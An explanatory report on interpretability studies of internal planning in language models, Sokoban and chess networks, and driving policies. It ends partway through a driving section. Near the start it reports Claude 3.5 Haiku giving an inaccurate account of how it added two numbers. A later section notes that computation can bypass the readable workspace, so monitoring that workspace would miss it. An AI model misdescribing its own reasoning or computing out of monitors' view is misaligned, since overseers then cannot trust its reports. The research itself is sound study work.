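A model's own description of its computation can be wrong. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated that the sum was near 92 while another computed its last digit, 5, and together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Researchers who traced the computation found no sign of that method.

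### Counting characters to place a line break

Old emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width. To continue such a text, a language model must determine after each word whether the next one still fits on the line. A person can do this easily by looking at the page, but the model receives a series of numbers standing for tokens, which don't directly show how long a line is.

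In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model assigned high probability to the correct breaks at every width they tested.

In one example, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word needs ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it, but only eight are left, so the model has to emit a newline.

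The model starts by estimating the length of the current line. Attention in each layer has several units called heads, which gather information from different earlier positions. Some heads in the bottom layer in effect multiply the number of tokens since the last newline by four, the approximate length of an average token, and then correct for unusually long or short tokens. Five of these heads together account for about 93% of the variation in line length. Adding heads from the next layer raises this to 97%.

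The model uses a similar method to estimate the width of earlier lines. Other heads compare the two estimates, each responding most strongly at a different distance from the limit. Their combined output represents the number of characters remaining. Near the top of the network, the model combines this number with the length of the predicted next word. If the word is too long to fit, features that predict a newline become active.

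Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by altering the model's hidden state, a six-dimensional part of which represents the length of the current line. When they erased this part, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a newline. When they replaced the count in the "aluminum" example with that of a longer or shorter line, the model changed whether it predicted a newline.

The word "aluminum" affects the model's decision even when the model emits a newline instead. The model has to identify the word, estimate its length and leave it for the next line if it doesn't fit. A single newline can therefore involve a lot of computation, though much of it runs in parallel, so it doesn't require a long chain of steps. The example doesn't show that the model plans far ahead, because it would need to predict "aluminum" anyway if there were enough room.

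*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the set-up with open-weight models and reports that a model's size alone does not determine how well it places line breaks.

### Results computed but not spoken

The features in these studies come from a replacement model that takes a lot of resources to build, and researchers have to interpret each feature. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic researchers in July 2026, describes a method that needs fewer resources. It looks for the parts of a hidden state that prepare a model to output a particular word, whether or not the model does so.

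They first measured how a small change to a hidden state would affect the top layer, both at the same position and at all later ones. They averaged this effect over positions in 1,000 texts. The result for each layer is a matrix, *J*. If *h* is a hidden state and *W* holds the model's output weights, the method scores every token in the vocabulary as

softmax(*W* · norm(*J h*)),

where "norm" rescales the numbers. A high score means that the hidden state tends to make the model emit that token now or later. The averaging removes effects that occur in only one kind of text.

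The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens. Usually no more than about 25 tokens are meaningfully active in a hidden state at once. The researchers use "J-space" for the part of the hidden state that such a small set can describe. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the hidden states. Its contents become readable about a third of the way through the network, and in the last few layers the token that the model is about to emit replaces them.

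To test whether the model uses the words in its J-space, the researchers swapped one for another and left the rest of the hidden state unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answers "8" when asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the J-space, though not in the question or the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered "6".

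The researchers repeated this with 50 two-step questions. The exchange produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which suggests that the Dallas example was not a fluke. To check whether the exchange worked only because the direction for "spider" already contained a trace of "8", they also exchanged the answers directly. Exchanging the intermediate word took effect about 17% earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, which would be surprising if it worked only by changing the answer.

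The method also found a planned rhyme. After a first line ending in "night", the J-space contained "fight", and the model wrote about "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" also changed an earlier word, as in the carrot couplet. The next word became "morning" instead of "coming", and the line ended in "morning light".

Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 while emitting only the final number. The intermediate values 21 and 42, and then the answer 49, became prominent in successively higher layers. Interventions confirmed that those layers mattered for the corresponding steps.

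In another test, Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then "seven", neither of which appears in the sentence. Here the model computed a result unrelated to the tokens it was emitting, although reading "seven" from a hidden state doesn't establish that later computation used it.

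### Some computation bypasses the words

The same researchers found that much of the model's computation does not pass through the J-space. They returned to the line-break task with eleven passages. When the model was only continuing a passage, almost no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping every number in the forties for its counterpart in the sixties did not change where the line broke. When they asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the swap changed one answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of that number, the answer changed from F to S.

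The model had the count in all three cases, but used a word-like form of it only when it had to report the count or use it in an unusual way. Someone monitoring the J-space during ordinary line-wrapping would see no sign of the counting.

The researchers also removed the most active J-space directions throughout the middle layers, except those for the words the model was about to emit. The strongest version of this intervention reduced accuracy on the two-step questions almost to zero. The model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. On school mathematics problems, performance fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers interpret this to mean that written steps replace computation that would otherwise have to happen in the J-space. If they are right, a format that forbids written steps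 makes the model depend more on intermediate results that it doesn't write out.

The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection", a trick that hides instructions in the text a model reads, appears as two separate words. It also can't show how the active words relate to one another, and some of its readings make no sense to a human. A word's absence from the readings is therefore weak evidence that the model has not computed the corresponding concept.

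### How common is planning?

The carrot couplet came from one commercial model whose weights are private. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) criticise the study for relying on a few persuasive examples that outsiders cannot reproduce. They tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, using a simpler intervention. For example, they calculated the average difference between hidden states at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain" and those at the end of lines that rhyme with "sick". They then added 1.5 times this difference to the hidden state at a single token and let the model write the next line.

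In nearly all of the models, steering towards a new rhyme produced that rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed correctly. Gemma2 9B, a Google model, originally followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards words like "light", the ending became "bathed in a golden light".

To test whether the earlier words led up to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked each model to complete what was left. All 23 models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, even though there was no longer a first line to rhyme with.

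The researchers found a similar effect with questions. When they steered a model from an answer like "eye" towards one like "heart", it wrote "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun. They conclude that planning is a universal mechanism, present even in models with 1 billion weights, though weaker in small ones.

The word "universal" needs some qualification. For most of the models, the intervention worked at the last word of the first line but had little effect at the newline. Changing the last word's hidden state may only change which sound the model later rhymes with. The model could retrieve that sound halfway through the second line and start preparing the ending only then. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads carried most of the rhyme information in the examples the researchers analysed, and they usually influenced the output towards the end of the line. This is still preparation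 for a later word, but it might begin only a few words in advance.

Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, report a more negative result from three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. Their probes could predict the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line boundary in all three families, and more reliably in larger models. But when they replaced hidden states, they found that only Gemma-3-27B used this information. This agrees fairly well with the results of Maar and colleagues, who found a strong effect at the newline only in that model and in Gemma2 9B, which is outside those three families. The other models can rhyme without storing a usable plan at the newline, so the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku is not the only one.

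Language models also appear to plan less when planning is defined more strictly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a representation as a plan only if it causes a particular later word or concept and also shapes the words before it. For example, a model that has planned to write "accountant" should first write "an". In Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, this ability grew with size, and the models with 4 billion to 8 billion weights had only the beginnings of the mechanism. On couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

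These studies give strong evidence that models prepare for later words. Preparing one or a few words ahead seems common, but planning a whole line from its start seems to depend on the model and may be rare. Most of the evidence comes from rhymes and short factual answers, where researchers know which word to look for. The same test is hard to run on an argument or a story, because many endings would be acceptable.

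### Does emitting words make the computation verbal?

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also raises the possibility that the output format shapes the internal computation. A language model can act only by emitting tokens, so intermediate results in a form close to its vocabulary may be convenient for later layers to use. The researchers predict that models able to generate images could develop a visual counterpart to the J-space. But they also suggest that the cause could instead be the models' inputs, which are mostly text, in which case changing only the output might make little difference.

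Their method cannot distinguish between these explanations because it searches only for directions that correspond to tokens. They did find that these directions matter more than their size would suggest. In a test with 90 two-step questions, swapping the J-space part of an intermediate result changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%. But all the questions had verbal answers, so we can't tell whether the same directions would matter as much in a model that had to draw or steer.

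In all of these intervention studies, the researchers changed hidden states and left the output format alone. Their results show that a network that emits one token at a time can compute more than the next token. They don't rule out that the format limits computation, since the same network might plan further ahead if it could emit a whole line at once or pass a full hidden state to its next step. Measuring any such limit requires comparing output formats.

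## What is found inside networks that emit only moves

Some networks play a game or navigate a building without ever reading or producing a word. They may output only moves, such as "left" or "knight to g6". If such a network plans ahead, its planning can't depend on a vocabulary of words.

Much of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a small grid onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push at the start can leave a box stuck in the wrong corner and make the puzzle unsolvable. This gives the player good reason to plan.

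In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network to play Sokoban by rewarding it for putting boxes on targets and finishing levels. They gave it no simulator for trying out moves and no search procedure. Their main network has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. It is recurrent, so it carries its hidden states between runs and between moves. Each hidden state is a grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers for each location.

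After a billion steps of training, this network solved 99% of levels it had not seen. A feed-forward network, which has no memory between moves, solved 96% with about 25 times as many weights. Three networks whose designers had built in parts of a planning algorithm solved between 56% and 84%.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, reasoning that an agent that plans should cope with unfamiliar puzzles and make good use of extra time. Their network, trained on levels with four boxes, performed only 3.5% worse on levels with seven. When they held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of harder levels, it solved about 5% more of them. A simpler recurrent network did not improve with the extra steps.

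This is how a planner would behave, but a large collection of good rules of thumb might produce similar results. To create their harder levels, the researchers first trained a small version of the network and erased its memory at every move. It still solved about 95% of the ordinary levels, so most of them evidently don't require a plan that lasts from one move to the next. This gives some reason to doubt that the behavior comes from planning.

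### A plan in the form of arrows

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in the hidden states of a network with the same design. They trained probes to predict two facts about each square of the board: the direction in which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". Each probe received only the 32 numbers for the square it was predicting.

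The researchers scored the probes with F1, which is 1 for perfect predictions and falls with both false alarms and misses. For box pushes, the middle-layer probes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 in each of the four directions. A probe might solve part of the puzzle itself, so the researchers trained others on the raw board. These scored only about 0.4, even when they received a square and its eight neighbours.

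When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. During the network's first few runs, several paths grew at a time, some forward from a box and others backward from a target. The researchers compare this to bidirectional search, a standard method that works from both ends of a problem at once. In some levels, the arrows first followed a short route that turned out to be blocked, then switched to a longer one.

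The network outputs one action per time step, but its plan seems to store where things will move, but not when, and the network seems to derive each action from that. Bush and colleagues tested whether it stores a list of future actions, such as "left, left, up, right", by training probes on a layer's whole hidden state to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the single-square ones but did only slightly better than probes trained on the raw board.

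The experiments on Claude suggested that a model that emits words may also tend to produce word-like intermediate results. The Sokoban network emits only moves but represents its plan as a map of arrows, which shows that the form of the output needn't determine the form of the plan. The network's grid of hidden states probably made such a map easy to learn, so the architecture may have influenced the plan's form more than the output did.

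In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) also found a plan in a network of this kind, from which they could predict the agent's actions about 50 steps in advance. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces the plan to particular channels of the hidden state and to small filters that extend a path from one square to the next.

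### Sending the agent the long way round

To find out whether the network uses the arrows, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the agent takes the short route. The researchers changed the hidden state at selected squares according to the formula

*g*′ = *g* + *w*,

where *g* is the list of 32 numbers for a square and *w* is the direction that a probe had learned to associate with a particular answer. They added the direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate arrow at the start of the long one.

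The researchers ran this test on 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. When they intervened in the top layer, the agent walked the long way round and solved the level in 98.8% of trials, against 27.8% with directions from untrained probes. In a second set of levels, they tried to make the agent push a box along a longer route. Interventions in the top layer succeeded in 80.6% of trials, against 4.1% with untrained probes. In the bottom layer, they succeeded in only 56.2%, against 31.5% with untrained probes.

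The researchers renewed the "never" signal at every step, so some of the effect may have come from just keeping the agent or the box off certain squares. But in the examples they show, the intervention also changed the arrows on squares the researchers had not altered, as we would expect if the network had formed a new plan. Researchers have since applied this kind of intervention to driving networks.

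### Time to think before the first move

Bush and colleagues also held the agent still for five steps, which gave the network fifteen extra runs through its three layers. Over these runs, the probes' predictions of the agent's later behaviour became more accurate. So the plan improved while the agent stood still, which helps explain why waiting lets it solve more levels. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode its plan well.

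Taufeeque and colleagues found that their agent sometimes gains time on its own by pacing in cycles at the start of a level, which lets the network run more times before the agent has to commit to a course of action. They showed that training encourages the pacing, even though the usual scoring deducts 0.01 points for every step.

The wasted moves resemble filler tokens but, unlike them, add serial depth, because each move extends a single chain of computation by nine layers. The agent can do this only because the game allows it to delay, which a network driving a car toward a junction could not do.

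How far ahead a network plans may also depend on how predictable the game is. Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of network on a small version of Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player. In what they call preliminary results, they found little sign of a plan for the whole episode, but they could use probes to predict which squares the agent would visit in the next sixteen steps.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

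Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program, which tries out sequences of moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats the board's 64 squares as tokens. In one forward pass, it produces a probability for every legal move. A very similar network has reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess without search, far better than most amateurs.

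Unlike the Sokoban agents, Leela learned from games in which an earlier network used search to choose its moves. Leela therefore had to approximate the result of a search in a single pass, which it could do by looking ahead itself or by recognising patterns that usually go with good moves.

Jenner and colleagues wanted chess positions that could not be solved by recognizing patterns alone. They started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded any in which a much smaller network gave more than a 10% probability to any of the solver's moves. They kept only those in which Leela gave each of the solver's moves at least 50% and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious, so that there was a single line of play to look for. This left about 22,500 puzzles. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White moves a rook to h4 with checkmate. The researchers call the rook move the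 third because they count the opponent's reply as a move.

For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a pawn, that spoiled the solution but had little effect on the smaller network's output. They ran Leela on both boards, then ran it again on the original board with the hidden state of one square in one layer replaced by its counterpart from the changed board. In layer 10, doing this to the landing square of the third move (h4 in the example) reduced the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13% on average. Excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, the largest effect from any other square was typically equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

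Leela's choice of a knight move to g6 depends on information stored at h4. One attention head in layer 12 often passes this information from the later move's square to the earlier one's. In over a tenth of the puzzles, cutting this single connection, one of about 1.5 million attention weights, reduced the probability of the correct move by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18%. A probe could also identify the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

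These results show that Leela can look ahead, but not how often it does. The 92% applies to positions that Leela solves and in which the opponent's reply is nearly forced. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% of the original collection. All the effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues say they don't expect Leela to look ahead in every position.

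### How far it looks, and when it plays something else

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, again counting both players' moves. The probes were less accurate for later moves. For the seventh move they did only somewhat better than on a random network, so the seventh move seems to be near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. Interfering with the fifth move's square had a strong effect in positions with some patterns of captures and almost none in positions with others.

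Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line of play per puzzle. Cruz used 609 positions that had an alternative line, and found that disrupting the squares of one line often led Leela to choose the other. This suggests that the network considers more than one continuation, although it doesn't show how the network compares them.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) applies Leela's output stage to the hidden states after each layer to find which move it would output there. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer, but a different move had replaced it by the end. This differs from missing a solution because it is too long. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, the paper collects 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. Nearly half of the forgotten ones end in checkmate.

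Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found the same three signs of look-ahead, with somewhat weaker effects. Of these puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela's final choice was a quiet move, neither a check nor a capture. The researchers suspected that the late layers favour safe play, which is usually sensible. When they altered the hidden states to weaken this preference, Leela found the correct move in 71.7% of cases. This change may not improve Leela's play in general, because any push towards aggressive play would probably help on puzzles that mostly involve sacrifices. But the result does show that a network can compute a solution and still output a different move. The output format can't be responsible, because Leela could always have chosen the correct move.

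Leela also has a second output, which estimates who will win from a given position. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this output gave a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the one Leela chose. A tester who looked only at Leela's moves would therefore underestimate what the same weights can do. The output format isn't the only difference, though, because comparing two moves this way takes a separate forward pass for each resulting position, and each pass starts with the move already on the board.

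### Three outputs for the same game

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested the choice of output more directly. They trained transformers on positions from 10 million chess games, using analysis of those positions by Stockfish, a leading engine that uses search. One network predicted the value of a move (the chance of winning after it), another predicted the value of the position itself, and a third, trained by behaviour cloning, predicted the move Stockfish would choose.

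The strongest network, with 270 million weights, predicted move values. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, without search during play. Jenner and colleagues describe it as similar in architecture and strength to the version of Leela they studied.

When Ruoss and colleagues trained all three kinds of network on the same games, the one that predicted move values did best. But it also had more training examples, because a position with thirty legal moves provides thirty move values and only one position value and one best move. When each network was given the same number of examples, the two that predicted values played about equally well, and the one that predicted moves remained weaker.

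The researchers suggest that the network trained to emit moves learned less because each training example contained less information. A label such as "play the knight" does not show whether the second-best move is nearly as good or loses at once. A value shows how good or bad a position is, though a network must compare several values to find the best move. If they are right, the gap is due to the training signal, and a network that emits moves might catch up if its training data included grades for all the alternatives.

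The three networks also used different amounts of computation during play. The network that predicted moves needed one forward pass per turn. The other two had to evaluate every legal move, so they needed about thirty passes in a position with thirty legal moves. These passes can run in parallel, so they don't form a longer chain of computation. But the network that evaluated positions was given the board after each candidate move, which provided one step of look-ahead that it didn't have to compute itself. Since the three networks also had different weights, the comparison measures the benefit of a whole method of training and playing, and can't isolate how much the output format alone restricts what a network computes.

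### A map in the memory of a blind agent

The Sokoban network had a grid in its hidden state from the start, but Wijmans and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, used general-purpose recurrent networks with no component designed for maps. They trained agents to travel to a point at a given distance and direction. The agents sensed only their own movement and output one step or turn at a time.

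The agents reached the goal about 95% of the time in new environments. They followed walls, detected collisions and took shortcuts, and they used memory of about 1,000 earlier steps. Their hidden states contained maps of the surroundings, and individual units responded to collisions. The maps were selective and depended on the task.

Each input described only the agent's latest movement, so the network had to build the map over hundreds of steps and keep it in memory. Like the arrows in Sokoban, the map contains far more information than the next turn can convey. It is also stronger evidence that such structures can arise from the demands of a task, since neither the output nor the network's design suggested a map.

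### How much computation fits before a move

The table gives the number of layers each network can apply in sequence, excluding the stages that read the board and produce the final output. Only the recurrent networks' totals grow from one move to the next.

| Network | Before the first move | By the tenth move |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent Sokoban network, three layers run three times | 9 | 90 |
| Recurrent Sokoban network, nine layers run once | 9 | 90 |
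| Feed-forward Sokoban network of Bush and colleagues | 24 | 24 |
| Leela without search | 15 | 15 |

The layers are of different kinds, so the numbers are only a rough guide, but they show that a recurrent network may have less serial depth at the first move, when a mistake can already be fatal. This may be why pacing is worth the extra moves.

A feed-forward network can still form a plan within a single pass. Bush and colleagues found that probes of their 24-layer network got better at predicting box pushes up to about layer 10, and at predicting the agent's own steps up to about layer 16. The network seems to plan where the boxes should go before it plans the agent's route. But it must recover the plan from the board at every move because it can't store partial plans, which Guez and colleagues mention as a weakness of feed-forward designs.

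Performance depends on more than serial depth. Guez and colleagues compared three networks with the same serial depth, each applying nine layers before each move: one had nine separate layers, one ran three layers three times, and one ran a single layer nine times. On harder levels, the network with nine separate layers eventually solved 94%, while the one with three layers solved 91.5%. On ordinary levels, the single-layer network did worse than either. Separate layers have more weights and can perform different operations.

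Sandmann and colleagues measured the effect of depth in Leela by removing the contribution of its last layers. The full network was rated 2268 in their tournament, compared with 1670 without the last layer and 1082 without the last four. Some of this drop probably occurs because earlier hidden states are not in the form the output stage requires. Even so, Leela appears to use all its depth, and researchers have begun to train chess networks that take extra latent steps before they move.

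Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. A network with a fixed number of layers that answers in one pass must therefore fail on some puzzles once boards are large enough, whatever its output format. Explicit search has an advantage even on small boards. On the hardest levels from Guez and colleagues, their best network solved 80% in less than 48 minutes, while a search program guided by a smaller network solved 94% in ten hours.

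## What is found inside driving networks

Driving requires less planning than Sokoban. On most stretches of road, a car only needs to stay in its lane and keep its speed, so a driving network could perform well while computing very little about the traffic around it.

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes the network that Nvidia later named PilotNet. It has nine layers and about 250,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards. It takes a single image from a front-facing camera and outputs 1/*r*, where *r* is the radius of the turn in metres, so driving straight gives 0. The researchers collected about 72 hours of human driving. They trained the network by adjusting its weights to reduce the difference between its output for each image and the driver's steering. On a typical drive in New Jersey, PilotNet steered about 98% of the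 time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another.

The researchers never explicitly trained the network to recognize roads, but when they gave it a picture of an unpaved road, the hidden states of its first two image-processing layers traced the road's outline. A picture of a forest without a road produced mostly noise. These two pictures are weak evidence that the network learned to detect roads, because a filter that responds to any long edge would also trace a road.

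Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) provided stronger evidence in a follow-up, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*. They looked for the parts of an image that most affect the steering by averaging the activity in each layer, enlarging the result to the size of the layer below, multiplying it by that layer's average, and repeating this down to the image. The method highlighted lane markings, the lower edges of cars and, where there were no markings, parked cars or grass at the roadside. It did not highlight a line from a pedestrian crossing, which is irrelevant to steering.

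The researchers then tested these highlights on 200 images. When they shifted only the highlighted regions sideways, the steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting everything else had a much smaller effect. PilotNet had therefore learned to pick out the things that matter for steering, with the steering angle as its only training signal.

The computation found inside PilotNet is perception rather than planning. PilotNet keeps no memory between images, and a single still image doesn't show whether the car ahead is moving. The researchers had also discarded all footage in which the driver changed lanes or turned, so the remaining footage involved little planning.

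### Hazards learned from steering and pedals

A driver may give the same brake command for a red light and a stopped lorry, so a network trained only on such commands might never learn to tell the two apart.

In *Action-based Representation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Codevilla and colleagues (2020) tested whether a driving network's hidden states contain information about hazards. They recorded about 50 hours of driving by an autopilot in CARLA, a driving simulator, and used behaviour cloning to train a network to copy the autopilot's steering, acceleration and braking. They then froze the part of the network that processes the input and trained linear probes on its hidden states. Each probe had to detect one kind of hazard within 10 metres in the car's own lane, in a town that was not in the network's training data.

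The table gives F1 scores multiplied by 100, so 100 would be perfect.

| How the network had learned before probing | Pedestrian | Vehicle | Red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (random weights) | 26 | 50 | 42 |
| Classifying labelled photographs | 37 | 75 | 47 |
| Judging whether two frames are consecutive | 47 | 53 | 53 |
| Copying the autopilot's actions | 47 | 81 | 75 |

Copying actions taught the network more about vehicles and red lights than a large collection of labelled photographs did. This counts against the strongest reading of the claim in *DriveVLA-W0* that a few control signals can't teach a network a rich representation of the world. But for pedestrians, the network did no better than one trained only to put video frames in order.

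The quality of the driving mattered too. Xiao and colleagues trained other networks to work out which action had led from one frame to the next, using 20 hours of either the autopilot's driving or random driving. The networks trained on the autopilot's driving scored 73 for red lights and 66 for vehicles, while those trained on random driving scored 59 and 49. This makes sense, because a car that moves at random doesn't stop for red lights, so its actions contain no information about them.

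All these probes test for hazards already in front of the car. They don't test whether the network predicts what will happen next or uses the information the probes detect.

### Good scores from the car's own speed

A network may well compute a great deal about its surroundings and hardly use it. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found this in UniAD and VAD, two leading systems at the time. Both have a fairly wide output, a path for the next three seconds. The usual test, on the nuScenes dataset, measured how far this path was from the one the human driver took.

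Li and colleagues built a small network that received only the car's speed, acceleration, heading and a driving command such as "turn left", with no camera input. Its average error was 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, which had cameras as well as the car's own state, and 0.46 for UniAD. The small network did well mainly because 73.9% of the nuScenes dataset is driving straight ahead, where the car's present motion is usually enough to predict its path.

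The researchers then replaced every camera image VAD received with a blank one. Object detection failed completely, but the average error of VAD's path rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they kept the images and halved the speed VAD received, the error rose to 3.19 metres, although VAD detected objects as well as it had with the original inputs. In this second test, a probe would have found the other cars in VAD's hidden states, but the path mostly followed the false speed.

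The cameras did make some difference. With blank images, the share of paths that hit another object rose from 0.33% to 0.54%, and paths crossed the edge of the road more often. The camera-free network also crossed the edge more often than UniAD or VAD did. The usual measure of error barely reflected these differences.

Li and colleagues also examined the hidden states of their own simple planner. These were most active for the area ahead of the car when the planner didn't receive the car's own state as an input, but for the area right around the car, and often behind it, when it did. The researchers concluded that the planner given the car's state had learned almost nothing useful from the images. Both versions output a path, so changing the input alone was enough to reduce what the network computed about the road, and this shortcut can't be unique to networks that output steering angles.

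### Probing for the next four seconds

The most direct evidence about prediction and planning comes from *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, June 2026), which examined three networks trained on recorded traffic scenes from Waymo, the self-driving company. Each scene lasts nine seconds and is divided into steps of a tenth of a second. The networks receive a list of positions, speeds and road features rather than camera images, so perception is largely done for them.

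Two of the networks are driving policies that output an action for the next step, such as a small change in position and heading. The first learned by behaviour cloning from up to 80,000 scenes. The second learned by reinforcement learning, driving in a simulator and receiving rewards, on up to 10,000 scenes. On new scenes, the reinforcement-learning policy reached its goal 98.9% of the time and hit another vehicle 2.3% of the time, compared with 58.7% and 7.3% for the cloned policy.

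The third network, from *SMART* (2024), outputs the future paths of many vehicles at once. It is more a traffic simulator than a driving system, so Jeon and colleagues picked one vehicle in each scene to represent the self-driving car and treated the vehicle nearest to it as the surrounding vehicle.

To test for prediction, the researchers divided the area around the car into an 8 by 8 grid of squares, each 12.5 metres on a side. They trained linear probes to predict from the hidden states which square a vehicle would occupy one, two, three and four seconds later. One set of probes predicted the positions of surrounding vehicles, and another predicted the position of the car itself, which the researchers treat as its plan.

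A vehicle's future position can be partly predicted from its present position and speed. The researchers therefore trained the same kind of probe on the network's raw input and subtracted its score from the original probe's score. This gain measures how much easier the network has made the prediction. The table shows the gain in F1, this time not multiplied by 100.

| Policy | Own position, 1 s | Own position, 4 s | Other vehicles, 1 s | Other vehicles, 4 s |
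|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, 80,000 scenes | 0.170 | 0.180 | 0.061 | 0.016 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1,000 scenes | 0.200 | 0.157 | 0.073 | 0.068 |
| Reinforcement learning, 5,000 scenes | 0.142 | 0.180 | 0.064 | 0.051 |
| Reinforcement learning, 10,000 scenes | 0.289 | 0.277 | 0.056 | −0.008 |

The columns for the car's own position are the most relevant to output format. Both policies output an action that covers a tenth of a second, yet their hidden states contain information about where the car will be forty actions, or four seconds, later. The gain is about as large at four seconds as at one.

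Some of this gain may come from simple arithmetic rather than planning. A linear probe can't multiply two inputs, so it would be poor at combining speed and direction into a future position. A network that did only this calculation would already outperform the raw-input probe.

The results for other vehicles are much weaker. The cloned policy's total F1 score for them stayed below 0.10, compared with more than 0.50 for its own position. The score was higher for vehicles going straight than for those turning or reversing. With more training data, the policy's hidden states increasingly favoured vehicles that would be close to the car a second later over more distant traffic. But they did not distinguish well between nearby vehicles that were coming closer and those that were moving away.

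### The last second before a crash

Average scores could hide good predictions in the few situations where they matter, so Jeon and colleagues looked at episodes in which a policy crashed into another vehicle. They compared the probabilities that the probes assigned to each square leading up to the crash with that square's average over whole episodes. If the network predicted the danger, the probabilities for the squares near the car should rise early.

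In the cloned policy, it was weak and scattered four, three and two seconds before the crash, and became concentrated near the car only in the last second (ten steps). A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres in that time and needs more than a second to stop, even with hard braking. The reinforcement learning policy showed a similar pattern, though it crashed so rarely that many squares had too few cases to analyse.

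The sample included only episodes that ended in a crash, so it left out any in which a policy predicted a danger three seconds ahead and avoided it by braking. The result therefore helps explain the crashes, but it can't show how often the policies predict danger in time. The researchers ran this analysis only on the two policies that output actions, so it doesn't show whether a network that outputs paths would have reacted sooner.

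In another test, the researchers removed other vehicles at random from 10,000 scenes. With all the other vehicles gone, both policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though an empty road should be easier to drive on. In one example without other vehicles, the car crashed after about four seconds, and the probes then no longer showed a plan that led to the goal. With the other vehicles present, the car also crashed, but its decoded plan still led to the goal and it recovered.

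Jeon and colleagues conclude that the policies rely spuriously on surrounding vehicles. For example, they may have learned to use other cars as a guide to where the road goes. Alternatively, an empty road may disrupt the whole computation because it is unfamiliar, since the recorded scenes nearly always contain traffic. The researchers point to this imbalance, and the harm shrank as they trained on more scenes. On either explanation, the cause is the training data and not the action output, which would have been enough to drive well on an empty road.

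### Correcting a prediction inside the network

Jeon and colleagues then tested whether the policies use their predictions of other vehicles. They adapted the method Bush and colleagues had used to make a Sokoban agent take a longer route.

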